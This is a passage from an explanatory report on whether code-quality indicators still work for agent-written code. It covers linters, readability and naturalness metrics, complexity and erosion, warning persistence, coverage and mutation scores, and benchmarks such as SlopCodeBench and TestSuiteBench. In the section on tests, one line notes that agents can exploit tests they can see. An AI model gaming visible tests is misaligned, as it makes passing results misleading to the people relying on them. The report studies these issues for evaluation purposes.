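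Release frequency can reflect a team's policy. The developers of Spawn, an online game largely maintained by agents, treat an hour without a release as the most severe kind of incident, according to an account quoted by Willison. Another team may delay updates to give others time to notice a malicious dependency.

These objections follow from how the metrics work and do not show how many projects have misleading numbers. Metrics that don't count events should be less affected. A list of the packages a program depends on is equally accurate whoever wrote the program, and maintainers can report in a survey how they are coping. Test coverage, the share of the code that runs during the tests, also measures the same thing whoever wrote the tests. But a test can run a line without checking its result, so whether high coverage still indicates good testing depends on the evidence about agents' tests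 discussed below.

### Comparing agent-built projects with one another

The studies of badges and Scorecard examined projects that people had mostly written by hand. Someone choosing a library at the end of 2026 may instead be comparing two agent-built projects that both have a clear README, passing tests and several hundred commits. No published study seems to have measured whether any of these indicators distinguishes better agent-built projects from worse ones.

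Commit counts vary widely among AI-generated projects, but perhaps mostly with the size of the task and how many agents the owner can afford to run. The number of other packages that depend on a library looks like a better proxy for quality, because each dependency reflects a decision by someone other than the library's owner. But agents also choose dependencies, and a new library has no dependents however good it is.

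A researcher could test this by taking agent-built libraries released in the same month, recording their indicators, and comparing defects a year later among those with similar numbers of users. The libraries would be hard to find because not every author discloses the use of AI. Hora and Robbes found that even projects with disclosure rules often use vague terms such as "significant" or "meaningful" use. Studying only the most-starred repositories, as researchers usually do, would also leave out most new libraries with few users, which people have little way to judge except by these indicators.

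## Comments, naming and idiomatic style

A programmer can judge the style of a project's source files in a minute or two, before working out what the code does. Descriptive names, useful comments and a consistent layout make code easier to read. Style also used to be evidence about the author, who had to know a language well to write idiomatic code (code written the way experienced users of the language would write it) and had to read some of a project to follow its conventions.

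A clear name helps a reader as much as it did before agents wrote code, but it is no longer evidence that whoever chose it understood what it names.

### Linters

A linter is a static analyser that mainly checks whether code follows conventions. It might report a name in the wrong format or an unnecessary `else`. Maintainers choose which rules apply to their project.

A clean linter result was never strong evidence of skill, because programmers already had formatters that fix a file's layout automatically. An agent can clear the other warnings too, by running the linter and editing the code until none are left.

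Linters also warn about choices that developers made on purpose. By convention, a Python name that begins with an underscore is for internal use, and other code should not use it. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 285,249 Python functions from GitHub projects with versions that language models wrote from the same descriptions. The linter Pylint found 202,259 breaches of the underscore convention in the human functions, but only about 7,000 in those by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Developers often break this convention on purpose, for example to make a program faster, so the lower count does not show that GPT-3.5 knew the projects better than they did.

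### Readability models and actual understanding

Researchers have also trained models to predict how readable a piece of code will be to people. Buse and Weimer had 120 people label 100 small snippets as readable or not, and trained a classifier to predict the labels from features such as the number of loops, blank lines and comments. Scalabrino and colleagues later added features based on words, such as how specific the names are and whether the comments use the same vocabulary as the code. The combined features predicted people's labels more accurately.

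Code that people find readable may still be hard to understand. A four-line snippet with clear names can call an unfamiliar library, leaving the reader unsure whether the call can fail or return nothing. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) therefore tested whether 121 metrics, including readability scores, could predict how well developers understood real code.

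The study used 50 methods (functions belonging to a class), each about 30 to 70 lines long, from ten Java systems. Sixty-three students and professional developers each received up to eight methods. For each method, they could look at related code and search the web, and then clicked a button to say whether they had understood it. Those who said yes answered three questions about the method with the code hidden. This produced 444 evaluations.

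Scalabrino and colleagues kept 73 metrics after removing those that largely duplicated one another. Of these, 51 had no meaningful correlation with any measure of understanding, and the strongest correlation was only about 0.16. The length of the longest line in a method, which Buse and Weimer had found was the best predictor of readability, had a correlation of −0.13 with whether people said they understood the code, while experience with Java had a correlation of 0.13.

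Models that combined many metrics did better, with correlations of up to 0.37 between predicted and actual scores on the questions. Their predictions were still off by about one question in three on average. Predictions of how long a reader would need were off by about two minutes, while the average time was less than two and a half minutes.

Differences between readers explain part of this failure. Scores varied slightly more between developers reading the same method than between methods read by the same developer. A metric computed from code has the same value for every reader, so it cannot predict these differences. Such metrics might better predict how well a typical reader would understand a method. The sample included 38 bachelor's students, whose difficulties may differ from those of a project's maintainers.

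In about a fifth of the evaluations, people said they had understood a method and then answered at most one of the three questions correctly. No metric had a correlation above 0.11 with this mistake. Scalabrino and colleagues interviewed five developers about one of the methods that had misled people. Three said they understood it, but one of them realized while explaining it that he didn't know why it contained a loop.

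### Naturalness

Programmers often repeat the same patterns, so a language model can often guess the next token (a name, word or symbol) in the code. Researchers call this predictability "naturalness". Hindle and colleagues found in 2012 that code is even more predictable than ordinary text, according to *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful* (2025).

The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average surprise of a language model at each token:

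H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ P(tᵢ | hᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and P(tᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the model assigned to token tᵢ given the preceding tokens hᵢ. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit of surprise, and a token with a probability of 1/64 adds 6 bits. If a line has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/64, its average surprise is (1 + 2 + 1 + 6)/4 = 2.5 bits. More natural code has a lower average. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is 2 to the power H, or about 5.7 for this line.

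*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) tested whether surprising code is more likely to be buggy. The study used 8,296 bug-fixing commits from ten Java projects and treated the lines they removed as buggy. It scored each line with a language model trained on other files in the same project and adjusted to the line's own file.

For fixes that removed at most two lines from a file, the buggy lines averaged about 1.7 bits more surprise than other lines, a difference of 0.56 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, a random buggy line would be more surprising than a random other line about 65% of the time. When Ray and colleagues included fixes that removed up to 30 lines, the difference fell to 0.26 standard deviations, and the same estimate fell to about 57%. Large fixes probably also remove many lines that weren't buggy.

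One of the bugs was in Netty, a networking library. A programmer had called `setSuccess` in a file that used `trySuccess` three times in similar places. The faulty line averaged 5.96 bits, and the corrected one 1.34.

Surprising lines are usually still correct, because bugs are rare. The data contained more than 600 unchanged lines for every buggy one, so even if surprising lines were three times as likely to be buggy, over 99% of them would have no known bug. Using raw surprise to choose which 5% of lines to inspect first was only 17% better than choosing at random. Comparing each line with others of the same type, and accounting for how often that type had contained bugs, made the method more than twice as good as chance.

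Some bugs were also natural. In one case, a developer copied a statement that used `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The buggy line had a low surprise score because the same statement already existed elsewhere in the project. Fixing the bug raised the line's score by 5.75 bits.

### When a language model writes the code

A language model writes code by choosing tokens to which it assigns a high probability, so its mistakes should resemble the `maxChunkSize` bug more often than the Netty one. The model continues a familiar pattern where the task required departing from it, which makes the wrong line more natural than the correct one.

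Generated code may also contain fewer unusual lines for a reviewer to examine. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites a study that found perplexity was more uniform in code written by language models than in code written by humans.

Improta and colleagues provide the largest test of these ideas, with 787,562 human functions in Python, Java and C and three generated versions of each. They measured surprise with simple models, each trained on code by one author, counting all the human programmers as one. In Python, GPT-3.5's code averaged 5.26 bits per token and human code 5.06, so the generated code was less predictable. The difference came from names. When they replaced all names and literal values with placeholders, human code was the least predictable in every language. In Python it averaged about 0.95 bits, compared with 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.75 for DeepSeek-Coder.

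The study then compared this second measure with the number of analyser warnings in each function, adjusting for length. More surprising human functions had slightly more warnings, with correlations of 0.05 to 0.06. For Python functions from DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, the correlations were −0.18 and −0.14, so more predictable functions tended to have more warnings. Many of the most predictable functions were boilerplate with unused arguments or almost empty classes. The negative correlation largely disappeared in C.

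These results show that predictable code can be poor, but not whether surprise still helps to locate real bugs. An analyser warning is usually not a confirmed bug, and replacing names with placeholders would make the faulty and corrected Netty lines identical.

The reversal may also be limited to older models. Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, 600 tasks chosen because earlier models had done badly on them. Its code had 933 warnings, compared with 947 for the human versions. The warnings were of similar kinds, without the older models' excess of boilerplate.

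Some evidence suggests that surprise is still useful. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that generated code was less likely to work when the model's entropy was higher. This entropy reflects the model's uncertainty about its own output. Someone running an agent might be able to record it, but a visitor to a repository has only the finished code, and scoring that code with a different model may not recover the same information.

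### Comments and docstrings

A docstring is a description at the start of a function that tells programmers how to use it. Comments elsewhere in the code usually explain a particular step. Researchers and tools can assess this documentation by its density, completeness or agreement with the code.

Comment density is the share of a file's lines that are comments, which a short script can calculate. A docstring is complete if it describes the function's purpose, every argument, the result and any errors the function can raise. A linter can check much of this by comparing the docstring with the function's argument list. A docstring agrees with the code if its description is true, and checking this requires knowing what the code does. The readability features based on shared vocabulary are a poor substitute, since "never enlarges the image" and "always enlarges the image" share almost the same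 words with the code.

The following Python function for an image resizer has a complete docstring:

```python
def fit_within(width, height, max_side=1024):
    """Scale image dimensions to fit within a square.

    The aspect ratio is preserved. Images that already
    fit are returned unchanged and are never enlarged.

    Args:
        width: Current width in pixels.
        height: Current height in pixels.
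        max_side: Largest allowed width or height.

    Returns:
        The new width and height, as a pair of integers.

    Raises:
        ValueError: If any argument is not positive.
    """
    if min(width, height, max_side) <= 0:
        raise ValueError("arguments must be positive")
    scale = max_side / max(width, height)
    return round(width * scale), round(height * scale)
```

The function correctly returns 1024 by 768 for a photograph of 4000 by 3000 pixels. It also returns 1024 by 768 for a 400 by 300 icon, although the docstring says small images are never enlarged. To match the docstring, `scale` should be `min(1, max_side / max(width, height))`.

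Documentation makes up 12 of the function's 17 non-blank lines, so its comment density is high. A linter that checks for missing descriptions would not flag it. The faulty line is also a common way to calculate a scale, so a measure of surprise would probably not flag that line either. A reader could find the problem by running the function on a small image and comparing the result with the docstring.

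A reader can't tell from the function alone whether the code or the docstring is wrong, because some callers may want small images enlarged. The mismatch is most dangerous for people who use the function without reading its body. Programmers who are changing the code may be at less risk. In an observational study of 28 developers that Scalabrino and colleagues cite, the developers preferred reading the source code or asking a colleague to consulting the documentation. The docstring could also influence a language model asked to judge the function, a problem discussed below.

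Researchers know much more about the quantity of comments in AI-generated code than about their accuracy. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao et al., 2026) matched 7,471 files that were probably AI-generated with older human files from the same repositories. The AI-generated files had a higher ratio of comments, but almost the same ratio of blank lines. Most structural differences in the code were very small, perhaps because developers revise generated code to suit the project.

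The method may have exaggerated the difference in comments. Mao and colleagues identified AI-generated code by looking for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", so every AI file in the sample had at least one comment. People who label their code this way may also write or keep more comments than others. The number of comment lines per file did not differ significantly between the two groups.

Neither of these large comparisons examined whether comments were true. Mao and colleagues counted them, while Improta and colleagues removed them before measuring naturalness and left documentation rules out of their analysis.

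Using Pylint, Improta and colleagues found about 27,000 unused arguments in the human-written Python functions and 213,000 in Qwen2.5-Coder's versions. They suspect that the models copied arguments from the description or the function's first line without using them. If a docstring describes such an argument, a caller can set it without changing the result. People wrote the descriptions in this experiment, so the error was in the generated code.

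An unused argument isn't always a mistake, because a function sometimes has to accept one to work with other code. The counts also come from older models and don't measure how often a current agent describes its own code incorrectly. Measuring that would require sampling docstrings and testing each statement in them against the function's behaviour.

### Why conventions are still worth following

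Conventions make code easier to read, whether a person or an agent wrote it. In the study of 28 developers, consistent conventions and meaningful names helped people understand software. Scalabrino and colleagues also cite a smaller experiment in which six graduate students carried out 44 maintenance tasks and needed less effort when the code was better organised and more self-descriptive.

Predictability may help for a similar reason. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* cites research by Goodkind and Bicknell in which people took longer to read more surprising tokens. If an image library always gives width before height, a programmer can read a new function without checking the order each time. A function that reverses the order may work correctly and still lead a programmer to make a mistake when next changing the code.

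These benefits are compatible with the weak correlations in the understandability study. Its 50 methods differed in purpose, libraries and much else besides style, and those differences may have mattered more than layout or naming. To isolate a convention's effect, researchers would need to give people two versions of the same method that differed only in whether they followed the convention.

The developers interviewed cared about style. All five complained that the hardest method had no comments, and one wanted repeated arguments aligned in a column so he could see at a glance that they were the same.

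Code can follow general good style and still break a project's own conventions. For example, an agent may write idiomatic Python that uses `width` in a project where every other function uses `w_px`. A maintainer can reasonably ask for a rename, and can add the convention to the linter's rules so that nobody has to check it in review again.

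## Structural code metrics: complexity, duplication and analyser warnings

Structural metrics describe how code is arranged, and a program can calculate them in seconds. They can expose problems in a project that follows all its conventions, such as a 900-line function that holds most of the logic, or the same forty lines repeated in five files. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) reports that in the 1990s Nortel routinely used such metrics to find risky parts of its software, and Bell Canada used guidelines based on them when buying software.

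### What the metrics count

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function. For most functions it equals the number of decision points, such as `if` statements and loops, plus one. The function `fit_within`, whose docstring wrongly promised never to enlarge an image, has one `if` and so a complexity of 2. Adding a second `if` that returns small images unchanged would fix the function but raise its complexity to 3, a worse score than the faulty version's. A newer variant, cognitive complexity, adds penalties for nesting, because an `if` inside a loop inside another `if` is harder to follow than the same three statements in sequence.

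The Maintainability Index combines several measures into one score, and higher scores are better. A common version is

MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L

Here C is cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines, and V is "volume", a measure of length based on how many operators and names the code contains. The index depends mostly on size. If a function's lines and volume both double, the index falls by 21.4 × ln 2, or about 15 points. If its complexity doubles from 10 to 20 and its length stays the same, the index falls by only 2.3 points.

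Clone measures give the share of lines that are copies of other lines. SonarQube, a widely used analyser, usually counts a block as a duplicate only if it contains at least ten repeated statements or 100 repeated tokens, so it would miss a one-line rounding rule copied into six places. It would also miss two functions that do the same job in different ways, a kind of duplication that matters for agents' pull requests, as discussed below.

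A warning count gives every analyser warning equal weight, so an unused variable counts as much as a hard-coded password. The count also depends on which rules a team has switched on. Larger programs usually have more warnings, so a fair comparison between projects needs at least a count per thousand lines of code.

### Do the metrics measure anything besides size?

Object-oriented programs group code into units called classes. One metric for these programs is coupling, which reflects how much a class depends on other classes. In theory, programmers find a heavily coupled class harder to understand and so make more mistakes in it. In *A Validation of Object-Oriented Metrics*, El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (1999) counted at least fourteen studies that had tested object-oriented metrics against real data.

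Almost none of the earlier studies had accounted for class size. A 2,000-line class will usually depend on more classes than a 50-line one, and it will also contain more faults because it has more code. Coupling would then correlate with faults even if it didn't cause them.

El Emam and colleagues tested this on a large telecommunications system written in C++, using faults that had caused failures in the field. Individually, the metrics were associated with faults, as earlier studies had found, but none remained so after the researchers adjusted for class size. Counting lines of code might therefore predict faults just as well. The study covered only one system, but according to Tahir and Xiao (2021), Zhou and colleagues also found in 2014 that class size had a significant confounding effect on most such metrics.

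Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The Confounding Effect of Class Size"*, objected that size is not a confounder. A confounder has to come before the metric causally, but developers can measure many of these metrics before they can measure size. If coupling makes classes longer, and longer classes have more faults, then adjusting for length would leave part of the harm that coupling does out of the estimate.

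This objection matters more to someone deciding whether to reduce coupling than to someone judging finished code, who can count the lines immediately and only wants to know whether a metric adds information beyond that count.

Some evidence suggests that structural metrics measure more than code size. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed about 2,200 GitHub projects month by month. After accounting for lines of code, it found that an increase in a project's complexity or analyser warnings predicted that its developers would add fewer lines the following month. This result is hard to explain if the metrics measure only size, although adding fewer lines isn't always a bad sign, since good changes can be small.

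### SlopCodeBench

Most coding benchmarks give an agent a single task, so it never has to deal with the consequences of a bad design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents repeatedly extend their own code. It contains 36 problems, divided into a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and the code it wrote before, but not the earlier conversation.

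In one problem, an agent must build a tool that searches source code. The first version handles only Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third matches patterns in the code's structure, the fourth can fix what it finds, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it later.

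The specifications describe only how the program should behave when run, and agents never see the tests, which might otherwise reveal a suitable design.

A checkpoint counts as strictly solved only if the code passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, solved 14.8% of checkpoints by this standard, and no model solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5's rate was 28.1% without the tests from earlier checkpoints, and 66.8% with only the tests of behaviour that the specification explicitly mentioned or showed. Newer models have since outperformed all 15.

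Some later papers report the fraction of tests that an agent's code passes. This fraction is not comparable with the strict solve rate, under which a program that passes 99 of 100 tests scores zero.

### How to calculate erosion

Structural erosion is the share of a codebase's complexity that sits in functions that are already highly complex. Orlanski and colleagues first give each function f a "mass" based on its cyclomatic complexity C and its number of lines L:

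mass(f) = C(f) × √L(f)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions. The following table applies this to a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the settings | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Save the picture | 5 | 25 | 5 × 5 = 25 |
| Process the picture | 12 | 100 | 12 × 10 = 120 |

Only the last function has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 120/161, or about 0.75. If a programmer splits that function into two, with complexities of 7 and 6, erosion falls to 0 because no function is above 10 any more, although every branch is still there. Total cyclomatic complexity rises from 21 to 22, because each function starts at 1.

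The split may or may not improve the code. If the original function cropped the picture and then resized it, programmers could now change either step without reading the other. If the split falls in the middle of a calculation and one half has to pass nine variables to the other, the code is harder to follow. Erosion is 0 in both cases, which is a problem if agents receive complexity scores as feedback, as discussed below.

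Orlanski and colleagues also tested whether erosion at one checkpoint predicted the agent's performance at the next. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next pass rate (−0.02) and a weak one with the cost of the agent's next change (0.17). Lines of code predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. Changing the threshold to 8 or 12, or changing the weight given to length, made little difference to the erosion results.

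Line count predicted the cost of an agent's next change better than erosion did, as El Emam and colleagues might have expected. Longer programs cost more to change partly because an agent has to read more code.

### Agents' code compared with human repositories

The other SlopCodeBench metric, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable used only once. Erosion rose during 77% of agents' attempts at a problem, and verbosity rose during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7.

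In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard library for reading command-line options with its own loop, which handled each of seven options with a nearly identical pair of branches.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each repository's history and treated the sequence like an agent's checkpoints.

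| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was therefore 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded. Erosion varied little with popularity among the human repositories, averaging 0.33 for projects with under 100 stars and 0.37 for those with at least 10,000.

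The rates of increase are harder to compare than the averages. A checkpoint adds a substantial feature to a small program, while a sampled commit may be any change to a large one, so the steps in the two columns are not equivalent. Verbosity also rose in most human repositories, but more slowly.

The averages are also an imperfect comparison between agents and people. The agents wrote short programs and were told only to satisfy the specification, while the human repositories were projects that people had chosen to maintain. The researchers also based some of their patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, which could make agents look worse than people with different bad habits. However, the growth in verbosity during the agents' work came almost entirely from duplication, which nearly doubled, while the rate at which code matched the patterns hardly changed.

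High verbosity is not always a mistake. Hugging Face's transformers library scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. This duplicates a lot of code, but it lets programmers change one family without affecting the others.

### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts that asked agents for better code. The "anti-slop" prompt listed things to avoid, including very large functions, deep nesting and variables used only once. The "plan-first" prompt told the agent to plan before writing code and to refactor afterwards.

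Orlanski and colleagues report the benefit differently in three parts of the paper. In the abstract, initial verbosity and erosion fall by up to a third. In the summary of results, the reduction is up to 34.8% for verbosity and 62.3% for erosion. The detailed results for the anti-slop prompt show reductions of 28% to 36% in verbosity and 34% to 58% in erosion, depending on the model.

The paper's average scores support the detailed results. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21 and its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. A reduction of "up to a third" is therefore about right for verbosity but much too low for erosion, which fell by more than half.

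Both prompts mostly gave the agents a better starting point. The code still got worse by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint, although GPT-5.4's code improved over time with the anti-slop prompt. The prompts raised costs by about 12% on average. GPT-5.5's strict solve rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt and to 8.2% with the plan-first prompt.

The anti-slop prompt also named several things the two metrics count, so some of the reduction would be likely even if the code had become no easier to change. Kadam tested quality prompts on other tasks and found no comparable benefit. With a single attempt per task, the prompts left complexity almost unchanged and increased the number of maintainability warnings for every model.

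### What happened in projects that adopted Cursor

Agents in a benchmark work without anyone reviewing their code. The Cursor study by He and colleagues, mentioned earlier, measured the same kinds of metrics in real projects. It covered 806 GitHub repositories whose developers had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and 1,380 similar repositories without one.

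The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. For example, if warnings rose by 50% in projects that adopted Cursor and by 15% in similar projects over the same period, the estimated effect would be a rise of about 30% (1.50/1.15). The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without Cursor. This assumption is more plausible because the two groups followed similar trends before adoption.

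In the first month after adoption, developers added roughly three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings rose by 30% and complexity by 42%, and these increases lasted. (He and colleagues give the rise in complexity as 25% in their discussion, which doesn't match their results.) Both increases were larger in projects where the people who had edited the Cursor file also made most of the commits.

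The complexity figure is the total cognitive complexity of the codebase. Because this total rises whenever a project grows, He and colleagues ran a second analysis that modelled changes in codebase size. In that analysis, the effect on warnings vanished, and complexity was only about 9% higher than in comparable projects without Cursor.

Most of the increase in warnings thus seems to come from having more code, not worse code. The team still has more warnings to deal with, but the increase doesn't show that a typical file has become 30% worse. The 9% is better evidence of a change in how the code is written, though it comes from tools that are now more than a year old.

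### Warnings that stay in the code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, collected 302,579 commits with an explicit mark of one of five AI assistants, from 6,299 repositories with at least 100 stars. They ran analysers on the code before and after each commit, and attributed a warning to the commit only if the warning was new and on a line the commit had changed.

More than 90% of the commits introduced no warnings. The other 27,677 introduced 484,366 warnings, an average of about 17.5 each, and 89% of these were code smells. AI-authored commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added more correctness problems than they removed and about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

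Liu and colleagues then checked the latest version of each repository and found that 22.7% of the warnings were still there. The share was similar for warnings more than nine months old (22.8%) and less than three months old (21.3%). This may mean that developers usually remove a warning soon or not at all, but the older commits also came from different tools and projects.

The study has no comparison with human commits, so it cannot show whether 22.7% is high. Developers may also remove a warning by accident when they delete a file. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 99 warnings by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms.

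Even the real problems differ greatly in importance, though each adds one to the total. In Firecrawl, a tool for extracting text from websites, the agent Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, so the program crashed whenever it reached that line. A maintainer fixed it 42 days later. In a PDF editor, Claude left an unused variable, which a maintainer removed the next day.

Like the Cursor study, this one measures only proxies. How much either result matters depends on whether cleaner structure reduces the effort needed for later work, which separate studies discussed below have tested.

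### Smaller differences and weaker evidence

The small structural differences that Mao and colleagues found between AI-generated and human code may partly reflect their method. They generally matched each piece of AI-generated code with human code within 20% of its length, which removed most differences caused by size. Developers had also chosen to keep the code in their study, whereas SlopCodeBench measured whatever the agents produced. SlopCodeBench's factor of two may therefore not hold for AI-generated code in general.

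Companies that sell code analysis tools have published figures. GitClear reports that the share of copied code has risen while the share of moved or refactored code has fallen. Sonar reports that a newer model passed more tests than its predecessor but made more severe mistakes. Kadam classes both reports as grey literature and does not use them as evidence about any technique.

These reports are weak evidence that AI tools cause the problems. The companies have a commercial interest in the results, and a trend across many projects could have other causes, such as a change in the mix of projects a company's customers work on. The Cursor study, which had a comparison group, estimated a 7% increase in duplication, with a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The increase was not statistically significant, but the study does not rule out a modest rise.

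## Tests, coverage and benchmark pass rates

An automated test runs the program, so it is more direct evidence of correctness than documentation, style or structure. A passing test shows that the program gave the expected result for one input, at least on that computer and with those versions of its libraries. It is much weaker evidence about other inputs, and no evidence about how easily a programmer could change the code.

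Every test combines an input with an oracle, which determines whether the result is right. The oracle is usually an assertion, a line of code that specifies the expected result. A faulty program can therefore pass its tests because no input triggers the fault or because the assertions allow a wrong result.

Wrong assertions are a particular risk when a coding agent writes both the program and its tests. Suppose the request says that neither side of a picture may exceed 200 pixels, but the agent takes 200 to be the required width. Its code resizes a picture of 300 by 600 pixels to 200 by 400, and its test expects that size. The test passes even though the correct size is 100 by 200, and it would fail if someone corrected the code.

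A person who tests their own code can make the same mistake. Agents can also exploit tests they can see, a separate problem discussed below.

### Coverage and mutation score

Line coverage, also called statement coverage, is the share of a program's executable lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is stricter and requires each decision, such as an `if`, to come out both true and false. The following function calculates a picture's new height when its width changes, and is meant never to enlarge a picture:

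```python
def scaled_height(width, height, new_width):
    if new_width >= width:
        return height
    return round(height * new_width / width)

def test_scaled_height():
    assert scaled_height(400, 300, 200) == 150
    assert scaled_height(400, 300, 800) == 300
```

The two assertions pass and run every line and both branches, so line and branch coverage are 100%. But when an image of a decorative line, 4000 by 8 pixels, is shrunk to a width of 200, the function returns a height of 0, which no image can have.

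Coverage would still be 100% if the test ignored the function's results. Mutation testing does check the assertions. A tool makes small changes to the program, producing faulty versions called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. The tests "kill" a mutant if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is

killed mutants / (killed mutants + surviving mutants),

leaving out equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original. Suppose a tool makes five changes to `scaled_height`:

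| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| `return height` becomes `return width` | Killed |
| `height * new_width` becomes `height / new_width` | Killed |
| `/ width` becomes `* width` | Killed |
| `round` becomes `int` | Survives |
| `>=` becomes `>` | Equivalent |

The mutation score is 3/4, or 75%. One mutant survives because neither assertion involves a fraction of a pixel. Adding a third assertion, that a 400 by 303 picture shrinks to a height of 152, kills it and raises the score to 100%. The zero-height bug is still there, because the function is missing a step that sets a minimum height of 1 and the mutation tool only alters existing code.

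The best-known study of coverage as an indicator of test quality is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), by Inozemtseva and Holmes. They generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many mutants each suite killed. Suites with higher coverage killed more, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage did not predict effectiveness any better.

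Detecting mutants is itself a proxy for detecting real faults, because mutants are artificial. Low coverage is still a useful warning, because tests cannot find a fault in a line they never run.

### What agents' tests find

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied code and tests that were both written by language models. Five models wrote 233,300 short programs, some from deliberately vague or incomplete descriptions, and 73,785 were faulty. The researchers discarded faults that a quarter or more of the available tests triggered. From each model's attempts at a task, they then kept the remaining fault that was hardest to trigger, which left 6,066 faults.

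They then assembled test suites from a pool of model-written tests, adding tests until each suite matched the coverage of the whole pool. On average, suites built for statement coverage triggered 32.9% of the faults, those for branch coverage 38.9%, and those for mutation score 32.2%. All three kinds of suite detected only about 1% to 2% of the faults. So in most cases where a test made the program produce a wrong answer, the test's assertion still passed.

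This may be because a model that sees faulty code tends to write assertions that match what the code does instead of what it should do, according to earlier research that Hamidi and colleagues cite. When they hid the code and had a model write new assertions from the task description, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case from 1% to 28.6%. Only the suites built for mutation score improved. The researchers say the others didn't improve because their inputs stayed the same, but that doesn't explain the difference, because this was true of all three kinds of suite.

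A team using agents would detect far more than 2% of its faults, because the study deliberately removed the easy ones. Most of the models were also small and cheap, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Results are much better when the code is right. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined patches that 18 models wrote for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real repository tasks. The agents had edited a test file in 81.5% of the patches. On 271 tasks, the researchers created 1,962 mutants of the patched code. The agents' added tests killed 68.1% of the mutants, the project's existing tests in the same files killed 45.6%, and the benchmark's own tests killed 77.1%.

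The comparison with existing tests favours the agents, because an agent writes its tests for the code it has just changed, while the older tests had other purposes. But the agents' tests also killed 102 mutants that the benchmark's tests missed.

Goel and colleagues included only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, so the agents had mostly understood the task. This may explain why the two studies' findings differ. Assertions copied from the behaviour of correct code will catch later changes that break it, but if the code is faulty, they will fail when someone fixes the fault. The suite passes at first in both cases, so a reader can't tell from a pass whether the tests are checking for correct or faulty behaviour.

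In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents no code, only a detailed specification of a command-line program, and asked for a complete test suite. The specifications have a median length of over 5,000 words. The benchmark covers 165 open source programs with an average of 74 mutants each, and each mutant breaks one requirement in the specification. A test counts as valid if the correct program passes it, and only valid tests can kill mutants. Separately, the agents wrote the programs from the same specifications.

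| Model | Valid tests | Mutants killed | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

Even the best agent's tests missed nearly half of the broken requirements. In one program, a command should accept several files, but the mutant ignored every file after the first. Claude Opus 5 tested the command with two files and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested it with only one and missed it. In another case, the program should have generated a script for the Elvish shell, but the mutant generated one for the Zsh shell instead. Claude's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned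 the right commands, so the Zsh script passed.

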